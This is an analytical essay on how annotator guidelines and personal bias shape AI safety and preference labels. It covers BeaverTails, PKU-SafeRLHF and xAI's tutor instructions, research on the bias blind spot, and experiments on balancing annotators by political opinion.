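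The researchers planned to recruit through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork to make the team more diverse. This would change the labels less than one might expect if the new workers had to pass the same trial and have their batches judged by the same standard, because most of the values in the safety labels came from the guidelines.

### What the guidelines treat as neutral

Under the guidelines, a safe answer on politics and other controversial topics should take a neutral position and present both sides. Their examples include eating dog meat, the American president and the Chinese government. An answer that describes most Trump supporters as poorly educated counts as unsafe. Some moral questions are exempt from this balance. Annotators are to treat it as settled that Hitler was a bad person, that Jews were victims of the Second World War and that the American government did not stage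 the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Few people would object to these exceptions, but the guidelines offer no test for deciding what else is settled. They also have a different rule for discrimination: an answer to a prejudiced question is unsafe unless it rebuts or discourages the prejudice. Suppose a user asks why immigrants commit so much crime. An annotator who files the question under politics will look for both sides, while one who files it under discrimination will look for a rebuttal, so each could reject an answer that the other accepts.

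The entry on violence covers arson, rape and street shootings, and also "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations". The paper's general definition of the category mentions only physical harm, threats, and help or incitement to violent or illegal acts, so a researcher who used the dataset without reading the annotators' instructions would have no reason to expect the category to include demonstrations. The authors may have meant only illegal or violent ones, since the list begins with "various direct crimes", but the wording isn't limited to those.

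Such a line can affect how a chatbot behaves. The researchers used the harmlessness labels to train a cost model, which gives unsafe answers a positive score C and safe answers a negative one. A separate reward model gives a helpfulness score R. They then trained Alpaca-7B to produce answers with a high value of

R − λC,

where the weight λ increases as long as the average cost is above zero.

Suppose a user asks whether to join a lawful march against rent rises. One answer encourages the user to go and scores R = 3 and C = 1. Another lists reasons for and against and scores R = 1 and C = −1. With λ = 0.5, R − λC is 2.5 for the encouraging answer and 1.5 for the other. With λ = 2, the totals are 1 and 3, so the model learns to prefer the answer that takes no side, because the guidelines treat encouragement as a danger.

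How often this happened is unknown. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied. BeaverTails records the category of harm, but readers can't tell from a label of "violence" whether the annotator was thinking of arson or a march.

The researchers' evaluation could not have exposed the problem either, because their instructions to GPT-4, which judged the answers, named the same 14 categories. GPT-4 judged the trained model more harmless than the original in 82.57% of comparisons, which is evidence that training made the model follow the researchers' definition of harm more closely.

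### When to invite annotators' opinions

Röttger and colleagues call guidelines "descriptive" if annotators are meant to give their own views and "prescriptive" if all annotators must apply the same view. They consider neither approach better in general and argue that the choice should depend on what the data is for.

Descriptive labels work like a survey and can show which judgements are widely shared and which depend on who is asked. A study cited by Röttger and colleagues found that people in eight countries all regarded support for mass murder as very harmful but differed strongly over sexually explicit language. Developers can also use these labels to train a model to predict the distribution of opinions, or to estimate how many users would accept a given decision.

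But a survey needs a defined population and enough respondents. One of the studies they cite collected toxicity judgements from 641 people on only 15 texts. BeaverTails averaged 3.34 annotators per pair, far too few to represent a population. It is also hard to tell whether a descriptive annotator who disagrees has a different opinion or made a mistake.

Prescriptive labels suit a developer who needs a model to apply a particular policy. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as an example. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied a rule or the rule is unclear, and the developer can correct both problems. Outsiders can also dispute the chosen view if the guidelines are public, as they can with the BeaverTails team's published line on demonstrations.

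The main objection to prescriptive labels is that someone has to choose which view the labels follow and may ignore minorities. Because guidelines leave gaps, Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even when the aim is to suppress personal opinion. Diverse annotators can point out that a rule is unclear or one-sided, but this helps only if the researchers are willing to change it. The BeaverTails team could hear such concerns because AIJet collected annotators' questions and discussed them with the researchers almost daily in April and May 2023.

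The safety labels in BeaverTails are prescriptive in practice, because the project rejects batches that depart too far from the researchers' answers. But the researchers also discuss the team's lack of diversity as a gap in the "representation of human preference", which is a descriptive aim. Rejecting those batches prevents the dataset from fully serving both purposes. The labels would be more accurately described as one research team's safety policy than as human preferences or universal values.

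### xAI's instructions to its tutors

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, calls its annotators tutors. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, published in February 2025, draws on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. xAI's training document lists ten principles, including "be unbiased", and tells tutors to watch for "woke ideology". It also rates sample answers as shining examples or violations.

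One sample question is whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok said yes but added that racism is often systemic and that its effects on marginalised groups may differ. The document rates this a violation because the qualification undermined what should have been "a hard yes". An answer about the American border also fails, because it listed the government's measures but left out its critics' views, and so did not give different viewpoints equal value. Elsewhere the document warns against claiming that both sides have merit when they do not.

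As in the BeaverTails guidelines, annotators must require balance on some questions and a definite answer on others, and the developer decides which are which. Under the BeaverTails rules, however, the more balanced of two similarly safe answers ranks higher for harmlessness, so the qualified answer about racism would probably beat a bare "yes". An annotator who moved from one project to the other could therefore reverse the label while following both sets of guidelines. Both developers could report high agreement and call the result neutral.

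xAI's workers disagreed about the purpose of the training. Four told Business Insider that it appeared to favour right-wing beliefs heavily, and one of them thought it was designed to filter out tutors with left-leaning views. Another, who had previous experience in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to requests for comment. If the suspicion about filtering is right, xAI was screening by agreement on politics, but the evidence is one anonymous worker's impression.

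It is also unclear how much the tutors' labels changed Grok. The New York Times asked successive versions of the chatbot 41 political questions. By 11 July 2025, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData (2025). The Decoder attributes the rightward shift to changes in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. A business version without those instructions gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompt had a larger effect than the tutors.

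Other developers use system prompts for the same purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic told Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, a policy brief from Stanford HAI, treats neutrality as something developers can only approximate and calls for more research into which approximations users value.

xAI pays its tutors far more than AIJet paid the BeaverTails team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* gives advertised rates of $45 to $100 an hour in September 2025, when the company dismissed about a third of its annotation team. xAI's *AI Tutor* (2026), an advertisement for humanities specialists, offers $35 to $75. In another advertisement xAI asks for people who can "steel-man opposing views", meaning present an opponent's case in its strongest form. That skill helps tutors to recognise a fair account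 of both sides, but it doesn't give them the authority to overrule a guideline that demands a hard yes.

### The successor dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF

The Peking University group released a larger set of categories and a new labelling process a year later. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe 265,000 question-answer pairs with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Pay relative to the minimum wage stayed about the same, but the team was much smaller:

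| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time annotators | 70 | 28 |
| Estimated average hourly pay | $7.02 to $9.09 | $8.02 to $9.07 |
| Beijing minimum cited | $3.55 | $3.69 |
| First check on finished labels | AIJet's checkers | GPT-4 |
| Agreement required by researchers | At least 90% | Above 85% |
| Annotators' agreement with researchers | 88–92% after two months | 83.8% |
| Similar backgrounds named as a limitation | Yes | No |

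GPT-4 now suggested labels with an analysis, which annotators weighed against the original answer before deciding. It then inspected 20% of the finished labels and sent back any batch in which fewer than 80% passed. Human checkers and researchers sampled the remaining batches. The researchers introduced this system because annotators had remained inconsistent even after extensive training and the human checkers could not keep up.

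Annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 82.3% of labels, but they had seen GPT-4's suggestion, and rejecting it could make GPT-4 more likely to return the batch. Their agreement therefore doesn't independently confirm that either was right. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did (86.2% against 83.8%). A developer who cares only about agreement could use this to justify replacing the annotators.

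The new categories changed the treatment of politics. BeaverTails had a category for controversial topics, in which a balanced answer was safe. PKU-SafeRLHF drops it and adds "Endangering National Security" and "Disrupting Public Order". Its guidelines give "discussing private reactionary topics" as an example of minor harm to national security, and rate expressing a wish to overthrow the government, without acting on it, as moderate harm. They also rate organising an unauthorised medium-sized protest as moderate harm, listing it under public order alongside deliberate damage to public facilities.

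Some of these rules depend on a particular country's laws. One of the sample questions that the researchers used to generate more harmful prompts comes from a user who wants to promote complete independence for Texas. Peaceful campaigning for independence is legal in the United States, yet the question appears in the same list as requests to poison a boss and launder drug money. The severity scale classes "inciting and organizing regional independence" as severe, the same level as a terrorist attack on national leaders.

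The researchers trained a filter on these labels and report that it identified unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2. A filter has an advantage when the test uses the same definitions it was trained on. If Llama Guard 2 accepts a discussion of independence that PKU-SafeRLHF labels unsafe, the test counts that as an error.

The 2024 paper does not repeat the admission about similar cultural backgrounds or report that the group recruited more widely. Its limitations section covers the dataset's size, overlap between categories and harms that the categories may miss.

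Researchers still train models on PKU-SafeRLHF. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes it as the work of 28 annotators with help from GPT-4. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses 10,000 of its examples and summarises the categories as insults, crime, emotional harm, privacy and others. *Suan* (2026) uses about 27,000 examples and turns the safety labels directly into preferences, so that the model learns to imitate the safe answer and avoid the unsafe one. If an annotator marked an answer unsafe because it supported an unauthorised protest, a model trained this way learns to avoid that answer without any record of the reason.

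## What studies of the bias blind spot say about self-reported neutrality

The BeaverTails researchers vouched for their annotators' effort to judge by universal values. An employer can also ask annotators directly whether they are neutral. The argument for relying on the answer has three premises:

1. Annotators know their own opinions.
2. They can tell whether those opinions are affecting their labels.
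3. They will answer honestly.

If all three hold, an annotator who says "I am neutral" probably is. People know many of their own opinions. Someone who wants stricter gun laws, for example, is usually aware of it. But they may not notice when such an opinion affects a judgement. Psychologists have found that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot.

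### Comparing oneself with other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, had 24 Stanford students read neutrally worded descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. When 30 students in the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates, the averages were closer, at 5.05 and 5.85, and the difference was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. In a survey at San Francisco airport, 76 travellers also considered themselves less biased than those around them.

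The students did not claim to be free of bias, since 5 on the scale meant "somewhat" susceptible. An annotator who says "I am neutral" makes a stronger claim than the students did.

Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, surveyed 661 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants rated themselves and the average American from 1 to 7 on 14 biases. On average, they rated themselves 1.48 points less biased. For 85.2% of participants, this gap was consistent enough across the 14 biases that it was unlikely to be due to chance. Only one person rated themselves significantly more biased than the average American. For the rest, about one in seven, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

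Two of the 14 biases are obviously relevant to safety labels. In an earlier sample, 172 people gave themselves an average rating of 3.45 for favouring their own race and gave the average American 5.01. For gender stereotyping, the ratings were 3.62 and 5.46.

These people can't all have been right about themselves. If the 661 were typical Americans and took "average" to mean the median, at most half could be less biased than average. At least 41% of those who made the claim (35 of the 85 percentage points) would then be mistaken, though the survey can't identify which ones.

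The basic result has held up well. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the Stanford classmates survey with 45 students in Hong Kong and two American samples of 303 and 621. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which prevents choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. The combined gap was 1.00 standard deviations, compared with 0.86 in the original.

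### Admitting bias in general but not in the instance

An annotator may agree that everyone has biases and still believe that each of their own labels was fair. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, tested this with 99 Cornell students. One group predicted how likely they were, compared with other students, to experience six events such as getting an attractive job offer or lung cancer. They then judged how much wishful thinking had influenced their predictions. Other groups judged a fellow student's predictions, or predictions that they or the average student might make. Students saw the least wishful thinking in predictions they had just made themselves. A second study, in which 127 students considered ratings of traits such as intelligence and likability, had the same result.

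Students in the second study also reported how they had looked for bias. Those judging themselves relied more on examining their own thoughts, and less on what they knew about how people generally behave, than those judging someone else. Examining one's own thoughts is a poor way to find bias if, as Ehrlinger and colleagues argue, most biases leave no conscious trace. A children's baseball umpire may notice how hard it is to call his own child out, but people more often remember trying to be fair.

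In the first study, students also suspected more bias in another student's predictions when those predictions were further from what most people would say (a correlation of 0.45). For their own predictions, the correlation was −0.01. Annotators who think this way would suspect bias in a colleague's unusual labels but not in their own.

Explaining a bias to people does not reliably make them admit it. Chandrashekar and colleagues had 621 Americans rate their own personalities and then read that people tend to rate themselves too favourably. Afterwards, 109 (18%) said an objective measure would rate them less favourably. Some of the other 82% must have rated themselves accurately, so that figure overstates how many were in denial. Still, the group had rated itself 6.4 for good traits on a scale where 5 meant average. An employer who teaches annotators about bias and then asks whether they are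 neutral should expect most to say yes.

### When a personal tie looks like insight

Honest annotators may also fail to report a strong connection to a topic because they see it as an advantage. Ehrlinger and colleagues approached 68 people at campus events about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Jewish participants and Arab or Muslim participants each thought the other side's background was more biasing than their own. The Arab and Muslim participants saw their own background as more illuminating than biasing, while the Jewish participants saw theirs as neither.

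In another study, students judged whether an imagined panel member's background would help or hinder that person in seeing an issue clearly. For 79 students the issue was whether Cornell should stop considering ethnicity in admissions. For 75 athletes it was whether to open the varsity teams' weight room to intramural athletes, who play in contests within the university. Positive numbers in the table mean that the background would help:

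| Students judging | Panel member from their own group | Panel member from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | +2.86 | −2.40 |
| White | +0.53 | −1.89 |
| Varsity athletes | +2.41 | −4.22 |
| Intramural athletes | +0.90 | −2.14 |

All four groups gave their own members a positive score and the other group a negative one. An annotator with family in Israel or Gaza could therefore sincerely answer "no" when asked if their background biases them. They might be partly right, because they may recognise a slur that others miss. But the same experience can also make them quicker to see hostility from one side than the other, and their answer doesn't help an employer tell the two effects apart.

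### Whether people who claim less bias have less

Scopelliti and colleagues found no evidence that people show a bias blind spot because they really are less biased than others. In their study, 100 participants took six tests of decision-making, such as whether they could ignore money already spent. Their scores were unrelated to the size of their blind spot.

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether people who claim to be less biased than others really are. The study gave 404 people six tasks, each designed to produce a particular bias, and asked them how prone they and other respondents were to those biases. Each task had two versions that pulled answers in different directions, and each participant saw only one. All six biases appeared. Only the halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with other good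 qualities, was weaker among people who claimed to be less biased than others.

Six independent tests at the usual significance threshold have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive, so even the halo result may be due to chance. Mandel and colleagues reject the charitable explanation, although a study that gave each person only one version of each task could have missed a weak relationship.

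They also found that people who did better on a reasoning test claimed a slightly larger advantage over others. These people showed less bias on three of the six tasks, but this did not account for their higher opinion of themselves. Hiring highly qualified annotators therefore does not guarantee more accurate claims of neutrality. Earlier research cited by Mandel and colleagues found that forensic experts see bias as a problem mainly in other forensic experts. Doctors likewise believe that drug companies' gifts influence their peers but not themselves, according to work cited by Chandrashekar and colleagues.

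Mandel and colleagues favour a different explanation, less damning of the people surveyed. In a typical study, participants read that people show a certain bias, then rate the average person and themselves. Participants who give the average person a high rating are repeating what the researchers just told them, but the description implies nothing definite about their own bias. In the first experiment, with 653 people, 74.4% rated others above the middle of the scale and 49.6% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others, as this explanation predicts. The explanation also fits the first Stanford survey, where students rated one of their parents about as favourably as themselves, because they knew their parents and didn't have to rely on the description.

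If this explanation is right, part of the blind spot comes from the questionnaire. The explanation fits the study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict less well, because that study's instructions presented insight and bias as equally possible. Even if it is right, it gives employers no more reason to trust a claim of neutrality, because the six tasks provided almost no evidence that people who claim to have little bias actually have little.

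Mandel and colleagues found only mixed support for the theory that people miss their own biases because they rely on introspection. Participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves. Differences in how they looked for bias explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. The blind spot is well established, but its cause remains uncertain.

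None of these studies involved safety or preference labels. They cast doubt on whether people can tell when they are biased, but experiments on labelling are needed to measure how much an annotator's opinions change the labels.

### Whether feeling objective increases discrimination

Experiments published by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen in 2007 suggest that asking workers to declare their neutrality could backfire, even if the employer means it only as a reminder to be fair. Uhlmann and Cohen prompted people to think of themselves as objective before evaluating job applicants. In the second experiment, men who held gender stereotypes and received this prompt rated male applicants above female ones. Uhlmann and Cohen argued that people who feel objective also feel entitled to act on their stereotypes.

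The finding is less well established than the blind spot itself. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports that a repeat of the second experiment with male students in Japan found no significant effects. Cultural differences could explain the result, but so could a weak or non-existent effect.

Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-based hiring discrimination as a function of equity norms and self-perceived objectivity*, studied age instead of gender. Participants evaluated a young or an old applicant for a job associated with youth. Either before or after the evaluation, they filled in a questionnaire that prompted them to see themselves as objective or as biased. People who thought of themselves as objective preferred the younger applicant, and exposure to equity norms, which call for equal treatment, did not change this preference. But when explaining their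 decisions, people exposed to the norms gave more importance to expertise and less to age.

An annotator told to be neutral might similarly describe their labels more neutrally without changing them. Feeling objective did not prevent discrimination in this experiment, but whether it makes discrimination worse is uncertain.

### What makes a control credible

A control is credible if biased annotators fail it noticeably more often than other annotators do, even if it makes some mistakes.

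An invented example shows how far a declaration of neutrality falls short. Suppose 40% of 1,000 candidates have a bias that would affect their labels. When the employer asks, 90% of the biased candidates and 95% of the others say they are neutral. That makes 360 biased candidates and 570 others, so the chance that someone who claims neutrality is biased is

360 / (360 + 570) = 38.7%.

Before the employer asked, 40% of the candidates were biased. Rejecting the 70 who did not claim neutrality removes 40 biased people and 30 unbiased ones, which leaves the pool almost as biased as before.

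The general rule uses odds. The odds of bias after a candidate passes a control are

odds before × (share of biased candidates who pass ÷ share of others who pass).

For the declaration, the ratio in brackets is 0.90 ÷ 0.95 = 0.95. A ratio of 1 would mean that passing gave no information. Asking again later would add little, since people tend to give the same answers. When Scopelliti and colleagues repeated their survey after eight days, the correlation between participants' two scores was 0.80.

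The employer could instead test the candidates with pairs of items that differ only in the group or party they mention, mixed in among ordinary items. Suppose 70% of the biased candidates treat the two versions differently, and 10% of the others do so by mistake. Then 120 biased candidates and 540 others pass, and the share of passing candidates who are biased drops to 18.2%.

A candidate who spots the pairs in this test can make the answers match, and the test detects only biases about the groups it includes. Some pairs may also deserve different labels, because an expression can be a slur against one group and harmless when applied to another. But unlike the declaration, the test produces a result that biased candidates may not be able to control.

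### How the pay incentive weakens the signal

The survey participants had little reason to lie, since their pay did not depend on claiming to be unbiased. Scopelliti and colleagues also found no relationship between the blind spot and a tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Most participants probably believed what they said, so an honest claim to be unbiased can still be inaccurate.

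Annotators who need work have another reason to say they are neutral. They could lose the job if they admit a bias, and a claim of neutrality is almost impossible to disprove. Some already guess what the client wants when they label, and it is obvious which answer a client wants to a question about neutrality.

Suppose that, with the job at stake, nine in ten of the candidates in the invented example who would have admitted a bias or expressed doubt now claim to be neutral. The claim then comes from 99% of the biased candidates and 99.5% of the others:

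| Control | Biased candidates who pass | Others who pass | Chance of bias after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40.0% |
| Declaration, nothing at stake | 90% | 95% | 38.7% |
| Declaration, job at stake | 99% | 99.5% | 39.9% |
| Paired items | 30% | 90% | 18.2% |

If the incentive influences biased candidates more than scrupulous ones, a claim of neutrality could even become a sign of bias. For example, if 98% of biased candidates and 95% of the others claimed neutrality, the chance that a candidate who claimed it was biased would rise to 40.7%. No study cited here shows that this happens among annotators.

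However, selecting people who are sure of their own objectivity may cause problems. Scopelliti and colleagues had 178 people estimate the weight of 30 household objects and then revise each estimate after seeing someone else's. Those with a larger bias blind spot moved less toward the other person's estimate. An annotator with the same habit would be harder to correct when a colleague or checker disagreed.

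### What annotators can usefully report

Self-reports are more useful when they concern facts. Annotators know whether they work for a political party, even though they may not know whether the job affects their labels. The employer can sometimes verify the answer, and a false statement about a job is easier to disprove than a false claim of neutrality. Useful questions might cover current employers, paid campaign work, or financial interests in companies whose products appear in the data.

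Such a question also doesn't ask people to judge their own ties. The annotator with family in Gaza or Israel might sincerely deny being biased but could easily say where their relatives live. The employer can then give certain items to someone else, or have people with different ties label the same items and compare the results. Automatically excluding everyone with a connection to a topic would be a mistake, because it would remove the people who know most about it. Questions about religion or political opinions also carry risks for annotators, and EU data protection law restricts them.

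Annotators can also report problems they are likely to notice. The Stanford students did not rate themselves better than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. In the larger replication, people did rate themselves better on these shortcomings, but the gap was about a third as large as for biases (0.34 against 1.00 standard deviations). By analogy, an annotator's report of being tired, upset by the material or confused by a guideline probably deserves more trust than a report of being unbiased.

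An admission of bias is more useful than a denial. In the invented example where candidates had nothing at stake, 40 of the 70 who did not claim neutrality were biased, or 57%, compared with 40% of all candidates. To keep receiving such admissions, the employer has to avoid penalizing annotators for them. It could let annotators skip an item they don't trust themselves to judge and give them another at the same pay.

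## Experiments that compare annotators' opinions with their labels

Annotators may not know whether their opinions affect their labels, but they can usually state those opinions, and researchers can then compare them with the labels. In 2018, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju designed such a test for a task with strict rules in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. Annotators label statements on disputed topics as biased or neutral and then give their own views on those topics.

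The design covers ten topics, including abortion, capital punishment and feminism. Each topic has a main statement, such as "Abortion should be legal", and four opinionated sentences from Wikipedia or ideological books, two on each side. Guidelines with examples explain the difference between biased and neutral wording, and annotators who can't decide may answer "I don't know". Annotators rate their agreement with each main statement on a five-point scale only after labelling, so the opinion questions can't influence the labels.

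Hube and colleagues expected annotators to call a sentence neutral more often when they agreed with it. One of their examples describes abortion as "the murder of a human baby embryo or fetus". Annotators who follow the guidelines should give that sentence the same label whether they support or oppose abortion, so any link between opinion and label is an error.

Including sentences from both sides lets researchers separate the effect of an annotator's opinion from general strictness. For example, an annotator might label as biased 16 of the 20 sentences they disagree with but only 10 of the 20 they agree with, a gap of 30 percentage points. A stricter annotator who labels 18 sentences in each group as biased has no gap.

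The same three researchers published a full experiment in 2019. According to *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), they found that annotators with strong opinions produced biased labels. As they had predicted, people were more likely to call a statement neutral if they shared its view.

Rules and examples therefore didn't remove the effect. Röttger and colleagues had more success with detailed criteria for hate speech. Biased wording in a sentence about abortion is probably harder to define with such criteria, which leaves more room for opinion.

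### Search results about zoos and social networks

Draws and colleagues measured how strongly annotators' opinions were related to their labels in a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They had 109 annotators rate search results on one of two questions, whether zoos should exist or whether social networking sites are good for society. Annotators placed each of the 643 results on a seven-point scale from "strongly opposing" to "strongly supporting" and reported their own stance on a similar scale. Those who supported a position tended to rate the results as more supportive of it (a correlation of 0.27).

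A correlation of this size describes a tendency across a group better than it predicts any one person's ratings. If both measures are normally distributed, about 59% of annotators with above-average support would also give above-average ratings, compared with 50% if their stance made no difference. The correlation may overstate the effect of opinion, because the analysis combined the two topics. If annotators liked zoos more than social networks, and the pages about zoos were more favourable, some correlation would appear even if every label were fair.

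Annotators' opinions don't always shift labels in the same direction. In the experiment by Hube and colleagues, annotators tended to label statements they agreed with as neutral. The same tendency would move supporters' ratings of supportive search results toward the middle of the scale, but the supporters in the pilot gave higher ratings. Developers therefore can't correct for opinions with one fixed adjustment and have to measure their effect on each kind of task.

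Draws and colleagues then removed pages without a clear stance and accepted only annotators with a record of very good work. They also expanded the study to nine topics and recruited in more countries. In this round, 56 annotators rated 480 pages. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.21 to 0.79, and the correlation between stance and rating fell to −0.07.

With 56 people, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.33 to 0.20, which excludes a correlation as large as the pilot's but not a smaller one. The study also can't show which change helped, because the researchers made them all at once. They suspected that ambiguous pages were the main source of bias. Annotators largely agreed about a page that called zoos an important part of responsible wildlife care, but not about one titled "Are Zoos Good Or Bad For Animals/Wildlife?"

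Developers can't always drop ambiguous items. A developer who wants a chatbot to set out both sides of a dispute needs labels for answers that do this, and such answers resemble texts that take no clear stance. If annotators' opinions have the most influence on how they label those texts, they will also have the most influence on the labels this developer needs.

### Why an opinion is more useful than a claim of neutrality

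Researchers can ask annotators "Should zoos exist?" and then check whether supporters and opponents label the same items differently. Annotators know their own opinions, so they can answer that question. To answer "Are you neutral about zoos?", they would have to assess their own judgement, which studies of the bias blind spot have found people do badly.

In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues reanalysed ratings that 200 American annotators had given to 180 political statements. They compared the ratings with professional fact-checkers' verdicts and found that annotators who were more confident in their labels made larger errors. Annotators also generally overestimated how true the statements were, and Republicans and very conservative people did so more than others.

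Annotators had a slight tendency, strongest among Republicans, to overestimate the truthfulness of their own side's statements most. Because almost everyone was too trusting, the average annotator judged the other side's statements more accurately than their own side's. The researchers used this analysis to form hypotheses, which they then tested on new data. The new data supported the general overestimation and the effect of overconfidence, and also linked accuracy to belief in science.

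Ten opinion questions take little time to answer, but annotators can lie. If a platform excluded people with strong views, annotators who needed the work would soon learn to choose the middle of the scale. Asking about opinions without penalising any answer avoids most of this problem.

Hube and colleagues suggest balancing the labels of people with different opinions, or giving less weight to annotators whose labels are strongly biased. Excluding people just for having strong opinions could do harm. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* combines a survey with data from Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts. Users with stronger political motives showed more political bias, but they flagged more posts and were at least as good at telling false posts from true ones.

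Those users chose to check posts without pay, so they may differ from annotators who label whatever appears in a queue. Still, someone who cares about abortion law may know which phrases each side uses and notice slant that others miss. A developer can use that person's knowledge by pairing their labels with those of an equally committed opponent.

### Moderates have a tendency of their own

A developer might try to avoid the problem by hiring only people who describe themselves as moderate. In 2010, Tae Yano and colleagues tested how annotators of different political identities judge political sentences. Annotators saw each sentence without its context and chose a label from "very liberal" to "very conservative", with "no bias" among the options.

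Hube and colleagues report that self-described moderates in this experiment perceived less bias. Conservatives perceived more, and saw it in both liberal and conservative sentences. Moderates made up a large majority of the annotators, so their lower sensitivity strongly influenced the whole dataset.

The result doesn't show that either group was wrong. Conservatives may have seen bias where there was none, or moderates may have overlooked mild bias because the wording was familiar to them. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right without an independent standard for how biased each sentence is. Hube and colleagues leave open which group's labels are more reliable.

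A pool of politically moderate annotators has a tendency of its own, even though each annotator may be telling the truth about supporting neither party. A classifier trained on their labels to detect slanted text will probably flag less of it. If they compare chatbot answers for balance, mildly slanted answers are more likely to pass.

Annotators who agree that a sentence is biased may not agree on the direction of the bias. Hube and colleagues cite an experiment by Mohit Iyyer and others in which annotators found bias in nearly 30% of cases without identifying a clear political leaning. Either a lack of knowledge about the topic or the annotators' own politics could explain this.

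### Politics and offensive language

Attitudes can also make the same annotator stricter with some texts and more lenient with others. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2022 that more conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to label anti-Black language as toxic. They were also more likely to label African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, as toxic.

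These effects can cancel out in an annotator's total. Suppose one annotator flags as toxic 30 of 100 racist posts and 30 of 100 harmless posts in African American English, while another flags 55 and 5. Both flag 60 of the 200 posts, so an employer would have to compare their flags by type of post to see the difference.

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, studied party identity using 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. Annotators said how offensive they found each comment and predicted how offensive supporters of other parties would find it, which the researchers call vicarious offence. Because the task asks for personal reactions, differences between the parties show how much the result depends on who is in the annotator pool. They are not errors, unlike the differences in the experiment by Hube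 and colleagues.

A pilot with 117 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk attracted far more Democrats than Republicans. For the main study, the researchers reserved places for each group. The table shows what the pilot's imbalance would do if three annotators drawn at random voted on each comment:

| Group | Share of pilot pool | Share of final pool | Chance of holding at least two of three places, pilot | Same, final pool |
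|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 35% | 73% | 28% |
| Republicans | 23% | 35% | 13% | 28% |
| Independents | 11% | 30% | 3% | 22% |

Democrats alone could have decided nearly three quarters of the votes in the pilot, and 46% of the panels would have had no Republicans.

Even with a balanced pool, the groups often disagreed. Democrats and Independents agreed most, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa) of 0.43. The groups disagreed more on comments about abortion or guns, and on guns some pairs agreed less than chance would predict. Republicans found 94% of comments containing one common swear word offensive, and Democrats found 88% offensive. But Democrats objected to some comments that contained no swearing and that Republicans accepted, such as one that dismissed the death toll from COVID-19.

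Finding a comment offensive is also different from wanting it removed. The table shows how many of the comments that each group found offensive it thought should not be on social media:

| Group | General politics | Guns | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Republicans | 23% | 26% | 21% |
| Independents | 17% | 14% | 21% |

Independents were more tolerant of offensive comments about general politics and guns, but not much more tolerant of those about abortion. A pool of Independents would therefore have its own preferences, much like the moderates in Yano's experiment. Independents aren't necessarily moderates, however, since someone can hold strong views without registering with a party.

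Democrats and Independents largely agreed on what Republicans would find offensive, but neither group predicted Republicans' actual answers well. Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups' answers. A developer with no Republican annotators can't make up for their absence by asking the others to imagine how Republicans would respond, and high agreement among those others could make the mistake harder to notice.

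### Balancing the pool

Weerasooriya and colleagues planned to have 20 annotators label each comment, with at least six from each group and two places open to anyone. At $0.10 a label, this costs $2 per comment, compared with $0.30 for a panel of three. A developer could use one person from each group at no more than the cost of an ordinary panel, but one person represents a party poorly.

Quotas also slow down recruitment. If annotators arrived in the same proportions as in the pilot, it would take an average of 55 people to fill the six places for Independents, even though each comment needed only 20 annotators. Annotators also still report their own party identity, and a Democrat who found only Republican places open would have a reason to lie. Asking about several political topics would make lying harder but not impossible.

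Recruiting equal numbers of annotators from each group doesn't give the groups equal influence either. On abortion, Independents agreed considerably with Republicans, so the two could often outvote the Democrat on a panel with one person from each group. On guns, Independents and Republicans agreed little or not at all, so they would be less likely to outvote the Democrat together. A developer can show these differences by reporting each group's labels separately.

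Evidence that balancing annotator pools reduces bias is still limited. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023) reports an experiment that found biases in how annotators identified political content, and preliminary evidence that combining labels from different kinds of people may reduce them. Whether content is political has a more definite answer than whether a comment is offensive. For judgements of offensiveness, a balanced pool can show the range of opinion but can't establish who is right.

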